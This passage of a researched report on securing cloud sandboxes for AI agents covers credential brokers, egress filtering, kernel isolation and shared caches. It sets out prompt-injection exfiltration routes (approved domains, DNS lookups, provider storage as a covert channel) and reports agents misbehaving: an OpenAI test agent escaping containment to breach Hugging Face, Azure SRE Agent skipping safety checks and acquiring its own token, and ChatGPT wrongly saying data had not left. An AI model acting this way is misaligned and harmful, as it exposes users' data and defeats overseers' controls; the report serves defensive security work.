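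Even with a broker, the sandbox usually has to hold something that identifies it. In OpenAI's service for customers who run agents in their own environments, this is a restricted key, which OpenAI says the agent's code can read. The key can only connect an environment to the service, so it is much less useful to a thief than the application's main key, which stays outside the environment.

### What can go wrong when the sandbox holds no secrets

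Keeping a credential out of the sandbox prevents it from being copied there, but doesn't protect against misuse of the credential, copying of other secrets that arrive as data, or mistakes in the broker.

In the git example, the hostile script can add its own change to the commit before the agent pushes it. The broker attaches the real credential because the push goes to the right branch, and none of the four designs checks what the code does. A reviewer may notice the change in the pull request, but many companies start a pipeline automatically after a push. Goel warns that pipelines often run with production credentials and network access that the agent's sandbox lacks. The pipelines' logs may also contain tokens that the agent can read. A company that uses a broker therefore also has to keep production credentials out of any pipeline that can run on unreviewed code.

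An authorised action can also be a mistake. Azure SRE Agent shut down a virtual machine after completing only three of its five safety checks, using a valid route and no stolen token. In production, Microsoft now lets the agent read without asking, holds every change for a person's approval and blocks deletions. It is building a separate guard that scores each proposed action by what it does, what it affects and how current the evidence is, so low-risk changes can go ahead without approval. Microsoft calls this the least settled part of its design.

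Secrets can also reach the agent as ordinary data. During one investigation, the Azure agent found a credential committed to a customer's code repository. It quoted the credential in its findings and saved it to memory with a note never to use it. By then it had spread to the agent's memory, helper agents and investigation notes, and no company's procedure for replacing exposed keys covers those places. A broker would not have helped, because the agent was only reading a file and never tried to log in with the credential. Some Azure commands have the same effect because they normally return a key or a connection string.

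Files often contain secrets. According to the Japanese technology site @IT (2026), the security company GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, and commits made with AI assistance contained secrets more than twice as often as those made without it.

Microsoft's remedy, which it is still piloting internally, is to inspect tool output and remove secrets before the model reads it. This is easier than the task Goel's content filter had, since many keys have a recognisable format. A password can be any string, though, and Microsoft promises protection only for secrets that the inspection detects.

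Signing in is a special case, because a successful login returns a new credential as data. The Azure agent once obtained its own GitHub token by getting a researcher to complete a login. Microsoft now issues and renews credentials entirely outside the microVM. Docker Sandboxes handles most logins on the host computer for the same reason. But Docker warns that if a third-party agent logs in from inside the sandbox, the real token stays there.

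### When the broker sends the key to the wrong place

The broker in Docker Sandboxes runs on the developer's computer, but it works much like Anthropic's GitHub proxy. The agent's requests carry a placeholder, and a proxy outside the microVM replaces it with the real key. Developers can install third-party kits, which are packaged agent configurations that declare which requests should carry a credential. The developer supplies the credential. Since version 0.43.0, Docker has also required the developer to approve credential use by third-party kits in the newer format, and it records the approved addresses. Kits in the older format need no approval.

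On 30 November 2026 Peyton Kennedy, a security researcher, disclosed in Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* that a Docker Sandboxes kit could get approval for a legitimate address and later send the real key to an attacker. Faisal (2026), in *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Let Malicious AI Agent Kits Steal Developers' API Keys*, explains that Docker had tied the approval to the name of the service, such as "anthropic", rather than to the kit or its version. Docker recorded the approved addresses but never checked requests against them, so if an update named a different address, the proxy would send the key there without asking again. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) adds that the security logs did not show that the proxy had attached a key, so the request looked legitimate.

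The flaw affected 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. Docker makes stored keys available to all sandboxes by default, so a single bad update could expose a key that every sandbox on the computer used. Endor Labs rated the flaw's severity 8.2 out of 10. PCQuest reports that the demonstration used a test credential and that the findings do not confirm widespread exploitation. Docker fixed the flaw on the day of disclosure in version 0.55.0, which enforces the approved addresses for both keys and login tokens.

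The key leaked from the broker because the kit's publisher could change the rule that told the broker where to send it, so the key never had to enter the sandbox and no code had to escape. Docker's approval step, an apparently explicit boundary, relied on the kit keeping the addresses the developer had seen. Microsoft found a related gap in its own system, where an MCP server could quietly expand what it offered after the company had accepted it, and the protocol had no way to detect the change. An approval is only meaningful if it covers a fixed version and destination, and if the broker checks both each time it attaches a credential. Endor Labs advises developers to review a kit again whenever they rerun it from a source whose contents can change.

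A broker's security also depends on the machine that stores its keys. Kennedy had earlier found a flaw in Docker's file-copying command that let a sandboxed agent read or overwrite files outside its approved folders, including SSH keys and cloud credentials on the developer's computer. Docker finished fixing the flaw in version 0.51.0, on 3 November. A cloud provider can keep the broker on a separate machine from any sandbox, but a broker that serves many customers may have access to all their credentials, so a similar mistake there would put far more credentials at risk.

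## Limiting what the sandbox can connect to

A credential broker keeps keys out of the sandbox, but the sandbox still holds whatever the agent is working on, such as source code, customer records or logs. If code there can connect to any server, it can send all of that data out. Egress control restricts which outside addresses a sandbox may connect to.

In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work. The prompt included a step to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's model-level defences check whether an action matches what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instruction. A rule against connections to unknown addresses would have stopped the transfer, and so would a rule against reading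 the credentials file.

### What a filter can see

To fetch a page, a program first looks up the server's numerical address through the domain name system (DNS). It then connects to that address and usually starts an encrypted connection with TLS, the protocol behind https addresses. The first message of the TLS handshake contains the hostname in readable form, and the server replies with a certificate that proves its right to that name. The program then sends its request, which is entirely encrypted and contains a method (GET to read something, POST to submit something), a path and headers.

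A filter that does not decrypt traffic can check only the hostname. The firewall of Vercel Sandbox, a service for running untrusted code, normally works this way. According to Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, it compares the hostname in the handshake with the customer's list and passes approved connections through without decrypting them. But the encrypted request has its own hostname field, which may name a different site. Some hosting networks serve many sites from the same machines and accept the mismatch, so a request can reach a site that nobody approved. Vercel advises customers to allow narrow hostnames whose servers host nothing else.

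A filter has to decrypt a request to check its method and path. It does this by acting as a certificate authority that the sandbox trusts, which lets it issue its own certificates. The filter presents a certificate in the real server's name, reads the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to the server. A broker adds credentials while the request is decrypted. Cloudflare (2026) creates a separate authority for each sandbox and never shares the private key between sandboxes. Vercel also creates one per sandbox, but decrypts traffic only for domains where a customer's rule requires it.

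In Vercel's firewall, a rule that names a method and a path selects the requests that receive a credential or go through the customer's own proxy. Other requests to the same domain still pass unchanged unless the customer adds a final rule that rejects them.

The firewall runs on the host, outside the microVM, so code in the sandbox cannot change it. That makes it an explicit boundary, although its protection depends on which connections the customer allows.

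### Four defaults and the routes around them

Codex cloud is offline while the agent works, unless the customer changes the setting. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, customers who turn access on can write their own list of allowed domains, start from a preset list, or allow all domains. They can also permit only the GET, HEAD and OPTIONS methods, which are meant for reading. Limiting the methods stops ordinary uploads, but a script can still send data out in the URL of a page it requests.

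Cursor's *Secrets & Network* describes the opposite default, in which cloud agents can reach the whole internet. The agents also run every terminal command without asking, and Cursor warns that planted instructions could lead an agent to upload code to a malicious site. Customers can restrict the agents to a list of allowed destinations, and administrators on enterprise plans can lock that choice for everyone. Claude Code administrators can't push such a list to every member's cloud environments, since each environment has its own.

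| Product | Default while the agent works | Other settings | Reachable at the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud | No internet | Customer's list, preset list, everything | Nothing |
| Claude Code cloud sessions | Trusted: package registries, GitHub, cloud toolkits | None, Custom (customer's list), Full | GitHub through a proxy, connectors, Anthropic's API |
| Cursor cloud agents | Any host | Default list plus additions, customer's list only | Cursor's own services, source-control providers |
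| Vercel Sandbox | Any host | Customer's rules, deny all | Nothing, including name lookups |

In Claude Code, the None network access level blocks only the session's own network connections. GitHub operations go through a separate proxy that the setting doesn't affect. Connectors, which link the agent to outside services, send their traffic through Anthropic's servers, so their hosts don't have to be on the allowlist. If a user has enabled a connector that can send email, a planted instruction could make the agent use it to send a file out of a session set to None. Users can remove connectors from a session, which may matter as much as the network level when the session handles private data.

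Claude Code's connection to Anthropic's API also stays open when network access is set to None, because the agent cannot work without its model. If the harness runs outside the sandbox, separate from the generated code, it can call the model from there, and the sandbox can be fully offline.

Web browsing can also get around the list. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* points out that web search and web fetching in Claude Cowork bypass its network controls. Anthropic documents this, but the Alliance considers it easy to miss and recommends turning web search off unless a task needs it.

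### An allowlist as a grant of power

Approving a domain lets the sandbox use every function that the domain's servers offer to anyone. Anthropic adopted this view, and the term "capability grant", after files left Cowork through Anthropic's own domain.

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* disclosed the problem in January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview. Cowork then ran generated code in a virtual machine on the user's computer and blocked most outside addresses, but it had to allow Anthropic's API. PromptArmor, a security company, played a user who connects a folder of confidential real-estate files and adds a document found online. The document contained hidden instructions for Claude to upload the largest file to Anthropic's file-storage service, using the attacker's access key. The proxy let the request through because the address was approved.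 The file arrived in the attacker's Anthropic account without Cowork asking the user for approval.

PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku, a small model. Claude Opus 4.5 resists planted instructions better, but it also sent out customer records in a separate test. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the weakness earlier in Anthropic's chat product, and Anthropic had acknowledged it but had not fixed it.

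Anthropic's eventual fix was a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. Anthropic put the proxy there because its servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's program.

A proxy inside the virtual machine would presumably not survive if the agent gained full control of the machine. Anthropic says that only two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms would survive this, because those two work from outside the machine. A cloud provider can avoid the problem by placing the proxy outside, because it can still tell which sandbox opened each connection. For example, when Vercel's firewall forwards a request to a customer's own proxy, it attaches a signed token that identifies the sandbox.

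Ready-made lists of allowed domains probably grant more access than most customers realise. OpenAI's "Common dependencies" preset for Codex contains about 70 domains, including github.com, google.com and azure.com. Anyone can rent a server with an address under azure.com. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case* (2026) reports that Rehberger demonstrated a leak from Codex through that domain and that the method still worked in May 2026. PromptArmor rates the preset high risk. It rates even a list the customer writes medium risk, because many useful services let an attacker supply a key for the attacker's own account, as happened with Cowork.

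Cursor gives a similar warning about its own uploads. Its agents save screenshots and logs to one storage location at Amazon, and customers who use a list must add that location. A wildcard entry, which covers every address of the same form, would let the agents reach all storage locations in that Amazon region, including any that an attacker has rented.

#### A provider's storage as a covert channel

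Checking whose key a request carries would not stop an attacker who had the customer's own key. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* (November 2026) describes a test in which researchers at the security company Darktrace took over a developer's machine in a simulated corporate network and collected the Claude credentials stored on it. They then directed Claude Code remotely through memory stores, which keep text files for agents between sessions. The researchers wrote each job into a shared file, and the agent wrote its results into another. After nine jobs, Claude Code had found a working account on the network, copied a 1 GB file and uploaded it to Anthropic's file storage.

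All of this traffic went to Anthropic's API, which Claude Code contacts anyway. A rule that admitted only the company's own keys would have allowed every request. Cowork's check is narrower, since it accepts only the token issued to one virtual machine, but an attacker who controlled the agent could still do whatever that token permits.

The test required a compromised machine and stolen credentials, so it shows how much data an approved channel can carry but little about how easily an attacker could get that far. It also involved an agent on a developer's machine, though cloud sessions of Claude Code can reach the same API at every network level. Darktrace found no flaw in Anthropic's platform and has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. Tim Bazalgette, Darktrace's chief AI officer, said that a standard API key can reach memory stores but credentials from an OAuth login cannot,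 so using an OAuth login would close this route for commands. He also said that OpenAI offers an equivalent of the file-upload service, though Darktrace tested only Anthropic's platform. The remaining defence is to watch for unusual behaviour, such as an agent suddenly sending far more data to its provider than usual.

### Approved servers that pass messages on

An approved server has network connections of its own, which the sandbox's filter does not control. In October 2026 the security startup AIR reported a flaw of this kind in Vercel Sandbox. Code in the sandbox could send a specially made certificate to an approved server, which would then contact an attacker's machine while processing it (Smalley, 2026, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*). That request could carry information out. The firewall allowed this because the sandbox itself had connected only to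 an approved server. The design relied on approved servers not contacting anyone else on the sandbox's behalf.

AIR found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, but could not rule it out. Niv Hoffman, AIR's co-founder, said the flaw was very hard to patch and that Vercel did not yet know how it would do so. Decrypting the traffic might help, because a firewall that opens its own connection to the server does not have to pass on a certificate from the sandbox. Vercel does not decrypt ordinary approved connections, and decrypting all of them would add work and expose their contents to the firewall. Two months before the flaw came to light, Vercel had announced a $1 million challenge to break its sandbox, including its firewall, according to ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox*.

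A similar assumption failed with worse results in July 2026. An agent that OpenAI was testing could reach only a short list of services, including a proxy for downloading software packages. GitLab (2026) explains that the agent used a vulnerability in that proxy to get onto the internet. It then broke into the production systems of the AI company Hugging Face and took datasets and cloud keys.

#### Name lookups

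A sandbox that blocks every ordinary connection can still leak data through domain name lookups. The domain name system is designed to pass a lookup from server to server until it reaches one that the domain's owner controls, so a program can send data to the owner by putting it in the name it looks up.

ChatGPT's environment for running code had this gap. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) showed that the environment blocked direct internet connections but allowed lookups. In one demonstration, a user uploaded laboratory results to a customised version of ChatGPT posing as a personal doctor, and the patient's name and the model's medical assessment went to the researchers' server. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not. The model operated on the assumption that the environment could not send data out,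 so it did not treat the lookups as a transfer or request approval. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself and finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026.

Amazon took longer to close the same gap in Bedrock AgentCore's Code Interpreter, whose Sandbox mode it had advertised as "complete isolation with no external access". According to BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026), the security company reported on 1 September 2025 that DNS lookups still left the sandbox. Amazon released a fix on 1 November but soon withdrew it, citing "other factors". In December it decided to change the documentation instead, saying the sandbox needed lookups to reach Amazon's storage service. BeyondTrust published its findings in March 2026, and Amazon closed the gap a month later.

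More than seven months passed between the report and the lasting fix. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also investigated the service and notes that customers cannot patch it themselves. Customers could only move to another network mode or reduce what the sandbox's role could read. The default role in Amazon's starter toolkit could read every storage bucket and every stored secret in the account.

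The remedy is to apply the same allowlist to DNS lookups as to connections. Vercel's firewall does this when a customer allows domains by name. If the customer allows only IP address ranges, lookups for any name still go through, even when every allowed address is on a private network.

#### Requests from the provider's own network

A provider's browsing service fetches pages from the provider's servers, so its requests don't pass through a filter around the sandbox. In 2025 the security company Radware described a leak, which it named ShadowLeak, that used this route in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. Instructions hidden in an email led the agent to send private information from the user's mailbox to an outside site. OpenAI fixed the problem before Radware published. Check Point Research reported that by March 2026 ChatGPT's web search prevented sensitive chat content from being sent out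 in the URLs it requested.

Anthropic also closed a related route when it fixed Cowork. The proxy stops the sandbox from asking Anthropic's servers to fetch outside addresses for it. The customer's list cannot block these requests, so the provider also has to apply rules to its browsing service.

### What strict limits cost

Azure SRE Agent uploaded a test screenshot to a free text-recognition site. No attacker was involved, so a filter for malicious instructions would have found none. Microsoft's default block on outgoing connections now prevents the upload, but it does not help the agent read the screenshot. When a limit blocks an improvised solution, the designers must either provide an approved one or accept that the task will fail.

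In *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, an article for Vercel, Tuttle (2026) writes that a fully offline sandbox cannot copy a code repository, install a package, call a model, query a database or upload a result. These are ordinary steps in a coding task. A harness or a broker outside the sandbox can handle some of them, but a program that tries to download something during a test will fail.

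Partial limits cause smaller problems that are harder to foresee. OpenAI acknowledges that finding the right domains may take trial and error. If a Cursor customer leaves out the storage location for screenshots, the agent keeps working but its uploads fail, and reviewers lose evidence of what it did. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, the GitHub proxy blocks downloads of release files from any repository the user has not attached to the session, which can break a setup script that worked on a developer's laptop.

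Changing the limits during a task recovers some of the loss. Codex does this by allowing network access during setup and removing it while the agent works. Vercel lets a customer replace the policy while the sandbox runs, so a task can start with access to a package registry, lose it before generated code runs, and briefly get access to one destination to deliver its result. This suits work whose needs are known in advance. An agent that finds it needs another package halfway through a repair is stuck unless someone restores access to the registry while untrusted code is already running.

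A list of allowed sites helps least with work that depends on the open web, because nobody can predict every site a research task will need. PromptArmor advises against unrestricted access unless the environment contains no sensitive data. A company could follow that advice by giving one sandbox web access but no private files, and another the private files but no web access. The offline agent would still read what the other one had collected, including any planted instructions. Those instructions could mislead it about the task, but code in its sandbox could not send the files out.

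## Isolating a run from the host and from other customers

Whereas a local agent that breaks out of its sandbox reaches the computer of the person who started it, a cloud agent reaches a server that belongs to the provider and may be running other customers' agents. The provider therefore has to separate each run from its own infrastructure and from its other customers, or tenants. When Claude runs code in the claude.ai chat product, the code runs entirely on Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic says it aims to protect its infrastructure and to protect tenants from each other.

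Running the harness on another computer keeps its tokens and records away from generated code, but that code still has to run on a server. The server's security depends largely on the kernel, the core of its operating system. Programs must use system calls to have the kernel open files, access the network or start other programs, and a flaw in how the kernel handles a call can give a hostile program control of the whole machine.

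### Which kernel handles the code's requests

A process sandbox runs the code as an ordinary program on the host and has the host's kernel refuse some of the program's system calls. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents one built for agents on developers' computers. The kernel enforces the sandbox's fixed rules, such as which folders the code may read, and a supervising program makes the decisions that can't be fixed in advance, such as whether to allow a connection to a particular address. Wang and Zheng assume that the kernel itself is sound, which is reasonable on a developer's own laptop but risky for a provider that runs strangers' code.

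A container gives the code its own view of files, processes and network connections, so the code appears to run on a separate machine. Its system calls still go to the host's kernel, and according to *Tracekit Box* (2026), a kernel bug in one container is therefore a bug in every container on that host. An agent can trigger such a bug by accident. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent crashed a kernel by running an ordinary file search on the platform where the Chinese company DeepSeek trains and tests its agents.

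gVisor keeps the container but puts a substitute kernel, called the Sentry, between the code and the host. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, the Sentry has its own implementation of every system call it supports and passes none straight through. The host in turn accepts only a small set of calls from the Sentry. Creating a host network socket is not among them unless host networking is on, and neither is opening a host file unless a mode called directfs is on. An attacker who takes over the Sentry still needs another flaw, reachable through those few calls, to get to the host. gVisor's *Containing a Real Vulnerability* (2020) applies this reasoning to an actual Linux flaw and concludes that it would not have led to an escape, though this is the project's own analysis of its own product.

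A microVM gives the code its own complete kernel, running on virtual hardware. According to *SideKernel* (2026), an attacker then faces a stripped-down guest kernel and, behind it, the virtual machine monitor, the host program that supplies the virtual hardware. Amazon's Firecracker is a monitor with only a few simple virtual devices, which leaves less code to attack. Amazon's Lambda service and the agent-sandbox providers E2B and Vercel use it.

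The table's start-up times come from Wang and Zheng and from *Nanvix* (Segarra, Penna and colleagues, 2026). The two groups measured them on different machines and in different ways. The counts per server come from Huang and colleagues.

| Design | Kernel that handles the code's calls | What a flaw in that kernel exposes | Start-up time | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Host's | Host and all neighbours | About 6–30 ms | Close to ordinary programs |
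| Container | Host's | Host and all neighbours | About 300 ms | At least 3,200 per server |
| Container with gVisor | Substitute kernel | That sandbox, unless the host has a reachable flaw too | About 160–200 ms | No comparable count |
| MicroVM | Its own guest kernel | That microVM, unless the monitor or hypervisor has a flaw too | 69 ms from a snapshot, about 1,055 ms from scratch | At least 800 per server |

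Firecracker's reported start-up time depends on what is measured. *Firecracker*, the 2020 paper that introduced it, reports less than 125 ms, but that covers only the time until the application's code begins. Segarra and colleagues timed a web request from sending to reply with nothing running beforehand, which includes setting up the network. Restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of a machine's memory, skips most of the boot. Segarra and colleagues also built a minimal virtual machine that replies in about 7 ms when a supporting machine for the same customer is already running. Most of the delay therefore comes from starting a general-purpose operating system, and little from the hardware boundary. The minimal virtual machine requires developers to recompile their programs for it.

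A one-second startup delay matters little for an agent's run, since the median microVM on DeepSeek's platform lived for 15.5 minutes. Memory matters more, because a sandbox holds its memory while it waits for the model to respond, and about 90% of DeepSeek's sandboxes used no more than 5% of the processor time they had requested. A microVM wastes some of that memory, since the host and the guest may each keep a copy of the same file, and the guest does not return unused memory by itself. DeepSeek cut peak memory use by 40% by letting microVMs share one copy of common files. Even so, Huang and colleagues report 3,200 containers per server but only 800 microVMs, which suggests that the stronger boundary needs several times as much hardware for agents that mostly wait.

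gVisor also seems to need a lot of hardware for short jobs that arrive in bursts. Segarra and colleagues replayed a minute of traffic from Huawei's cloud, starting a fresh sandbox for every request, and estimated that the full load would need 100 servers with Firecracker and 500 with gVisor. A single gVisor sandbox started faster than a freshly booted Firecracker machine, but gVisor slowed sooner under load. The ratio is rough because the test raised the load in large steps and represents an extreme case.

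gVisor and virtual machines differ less in security. Anthropic rates both "excellent" if correctly set up, and says the strength of plain containers depends on their setup.

#### One boundary may provide only one of the separations

If every run has its own microVM, the same boundary protects the provider and the neighbours. Other layouts protect one without the other. DeepSeek runs its containers inside larger virtual machines, so an attacker who defeats the shared kernel can reach the other containers in that virtual machine but still has to escape it to reach the physical server. DeepSeek can accept this because all the work belongs to one company. It also isolates users from one another to contain kernel faults, which lowers density somewhat. A public provider can give each customer a separate virtual machine for its containers, which Segarra and colleagues describe as a common approach.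 The customer's own agents then share a kernel.

Separate kernels do not stop side channels, in which a program infers a neighbour's data from the neighbour's effects on shared hardware, for example by timing memory access. gVisor offers no general protection against them, and a virtual machine can also leak data to another on the same physical processor core. Segarra and colleagues therefore rule out running different customers on paired threads of one core or merging identical pages of their memory, though both practices save hardware. Providers that follow these rules can fit fewer customers on each machine, and a customer usually cannot check whether a provider follows them.

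All these designs protect the server from the run, but protecting the run from the server requires something else, such as a virtual machine that its operator cannot access.

### Disposable runs and saved environments

The simplest way to stop one run from affecting the next is to destroy its sandbox. claude.ai gives every session its own temporary filesystem. But a new sandbox usually lacks the packages a task needs, and fetching them takes much longer than starting a microVM. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started a container whose image held three common Python packages, with nothing stored on the server in advance. It was ready after 17.4 seconds, including 15 seconds to download and unpack the layer with the packages. In a separate test, restoring a snapshot with one such package already in memory took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

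Providers therefore save environments and reuse them, so what they save matters for security. DeepSeek stacks read-only layers, which many sandboxes share, under a writable layer that belongs to one sandbox. A run's changes go only into its own writable layer. This isolation fails when someone saves a used sandbox as a template, as DeepSeek's agents do when they build environments for other agents. The platform then removes leftovers from the writable layer, because the leftovers might include the reference answers to a task.

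A snapshot of a running machine needs more care because it also preserves memory. Segarra and colleagues say that a provider can safely reuse a snapshot across customers only if it contains no customer code and nothing that customer code has influenced, such as the state of a language's compiler. The restored machine must also refresh its source of randomness, or two copies could generate the same secret keys.

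Reusing a live sandbox is even riskier. DeepSeek runs short, stateless jobs in existing containers and then does what Huang and colleagues call "best-effort cleanup". That may be enough for jobs from one company's training system, but cleaning up after hostile code requires finding everything it changed. Deleting the sandbox avoids the need for that search.

Some state has to persist between runs because users want it to. Anthropic lists product memory, CLAUDE.md files, mounted workspaces and the folders where scheduled agents keep their notes. An instruction planted in any of these comes back whenever the agent starts, even if the provider completely destroyed the previous sandbox.

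### A cache shared by colleagues

Colleagues who use the same environment on Codex cloud's Business and Enterprise plans can share a saved container for up to 12 hours. Whether one colleague's task can affect another's depends on when Codex saves the container. According to OpenAI, Codex checks out the repository's default branch, runs the setup script, and saves the result. Each later task resumes from the saved container, switches to its own branch, and may run a maintenance script to update packages.

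Codex saves the container before any agent starts, so Ana's agent should have no way to leave anything in the saved container, even if a planted instruction takes over the agent. Code on her unmerged branch also stays out of the saved container, because setup runs on the default branch.

Only the results of setup can pass from one task to another. A malicious package is a greater danger than a secret left in a file, because it runs with internet access during setup and can alter other programs in the container, including the test runner. Ben's task and everyone else's would then start from the altered container until the cache expires. Their agents work offline by default, which makes it hard for the altered program to send code out. It could still report that failing tests had passed, or make changes to files that reviewers would attribute to the agent.

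The maintenance script may be a weaker point. It runs after Codex checks out Ben's branch and, in the order OpenAI gives, before Codex applies the agent's internet limits. If the script called an altered program, that program would apparently have access to both Ben's code and the internet.

Codex discards the cache automatically when someone changes the setup script, the maintenance script, the environment variables or the secrets. It doesn't do so when a package turns out to be malicious, so someone has to reset the cache by hand. Teams can reduce the risk by pinning exact package versions and reviewing changes to the default branch as carefully as production code, because those changes now affect every colleague's agent. They can also give sensitive projects their own environment with fewer users. Tenant isolation doesn't help here because Ana and Ben belong to the same customer.

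### Do home-made parts fail first?

Anthropic reports that hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp (the Linux filter on system calls) have been dependable across its products, but a proxy it wrote itself let files leave Cowork through an approved domain. It concludes that custom-built layers are the weakest. Before it launched code execution in claude.ai, it had already focused its reviews on the newer parts it had built around gVisor, reasoning that well-resourced attackers had been testing gVisor and seccomp since long before agents existed.

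Other failures fit this pattern. The gaps that Microsoft recently closed in Azure SRE Agent were in its own enforcement layers, and Docker's key leak came from its own credential broker. Ziv Karliner of Pillar Security, which researches agent security, writes in SC Media that his team presented seven case studies of sandbox escapes in popular coding tools. In those cases the trouble came from trusted software outside the sandbox that interacted with the restricted agent.

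Mature isolation software also fails. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, cites a 2024 flaw in runc, a program that many container systems use to start containers. runc left open a reference to a folder on the host, which a malicious container could use to reach the host's files. The developers have since fixed the flaw. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a tester who set the model GPT 5.6-Cyber against an off-the-shelf virtual machine and concluded that such a machine cannot contain a cyber-capable agent. The tester blamed the amount of code open to attack, so a microVM with few devices should do better, though how much better is unknown.

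No one has the data to settle the question. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never test isolation designs against one another on a shared benchmark. Public incidents are also a skewed sample, because anyone with an ordinary account can discover that a proxy lets files out, while escaping from a hypervisor takes rare skill. People who do escape may also have reasons not to disclose it.

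The Cowork case suggests a narrower version of Anthropic's rule. Cowork's proxy worked as designed, but Anthropic hadn't considered that outsiders could have accounts at the domain its policy approved. A mature proxy in place of the home-made code would have enforced the same mistaken policy. Thousands of companies help find a hypervisor's flaws because it has roughly the same job in every product, while a proxy's policy is specific to one company and tested only by that company and its attackers. Providers therefore have good reason to use established isolation software and spend most of their testing on the rules around it, provided they keep that software patched.

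### Scoring a sandbox

"Sandboxed" can refer to any of these designs, and a provider that uses the word has promised little. In March 2026 a developer who writes as georgebuilds, in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, proposed scoring each product on seven layers. Each layer gets a strength from 0 to 4:

- 0: nothing enforces the limit.
- 1: the limit is cooperative, and the code can ignore it.
- 2: software enforces it, and the code cannot bypass it from inside, but an operator could reconfigure it.
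- 3: the kernel enforces it, and nobody can undo it once it applies.
- 4: the limit is structural, because the thing to protect does not exist inside the sandbox.

A second score, from 0 to 3, records how finely the user can adjust the control. These are some of the published strengths, with a dash where a product has no control:

| Layer | E2B | Claude Code, local | E2B plus Warden, a policy tool |
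|---|---|---|---|
| Separation from the host | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Resource limits | 4 | – | 4 |
| Files | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Network | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Credentials | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Control of actions | – | 2 | 2 |
| Audit | 1 | 2 | 2 |

E2B puts one of the strongest boundaries available around a run, but code inside the run can read the run's secrets. georgebuilds considers a strong virtual machine with an open network and exposed credentials the most common setup, and calls it a false sense of security. Under the scheme, data theft counts as addressed only if files, network and credentials all score at least 2. E2B and Claude Code both fail on credentials, but E2B reaches the threshold when Warden is added.

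The combined column takes the higher score in each layer, which assumes that the two products together cover every route. That assumption can fail, as the unguarded second channel in Microsoft's system shows. A 4 for a microVM is also generous, since the monitor beneath it is still open to attack. The scale measures how hard a control is to bypass, not whether its rules are sensible, so Cowork would probably have met the data-theft threshold even while its files were leaving through an approved domain.

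The scores are provisional. georgebuilds has published 26 of them as version 1.0, pending review, and most are based on documentation instead of tests, according to TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, written by the chief executive of the software company Coder. After OpenAI failed to contain its models during an evaluation in July 2026, the chief executive tried to score the evaluation environment but mostly could not, because too little about it was public. The article also points out that no layer covers the response to a containment failure, such as stopping the agent or replacing its credentials, and that the audit score doesn't measure how quickly a warning reaches a person. None of the seven layers covers who else shares a saved environment, so two services could receive identical scores even if one gives every user a fresh container and the other gives a whole team the same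 cached one.

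## Whose authority a shared agent acts with

Even when customers are kept apart, colleagues who share an agent may have different permissions. A company may connect one operations agent to production systems for a whole team, where some users can only view those systems, some can change them, and a few can grant permissions to others. The agent needs enough access to serve the most privileged users, so the least privileged can ask it to do things they are not allowed to do themselves.

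### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case from the late 1970s at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which turns source code into a working program, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler had a licence to write any file in its own folder because it kept usage statistics there. Tymshare's billing records were in the same folder. When one customer named the billing file as the place for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the licence, and the compiler overwrote the records.

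The customer never had permission to write that file. The compiler held authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and had no way to indicate which one it was using for which file. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise the holder to use it. If customers had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, nobody without access to the billing file could have named it as the output. Microsoft's single-use credential handles are similar, because each one is tied to the operation it authorises.

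An agent is easier to confuse than a compiler because any sentence it reads may affect what it does. Goel describes a company agent whose credentials give it access to all of the company's source code and internal services. A developer without access to a repository can ask the agent for the code in it. Anyone who takes over that developer's account also gains the agent's access, without exploiting a software flaw.

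### Tokens issued on the caller's behalf

One remedy is an on-behalf-of token. The user signs in, and the agent's service exchanges proof of the sign-in for a token that names the user and works with one other system. That system then applies the user's own permissions, so it refuses the same requests through the agent as it would from the user directly. Goel lists the drawbacks as extra machinery for managing tokens, workflows that break when permissions are narrow, and less autonomy than an agent with its own lasting identity. The method also needs a signed-in user, and there is none when an alert starts an investigation at three in the morning. Anthropic regards it as an open question whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit its user's, and expects the answer to be a blend.

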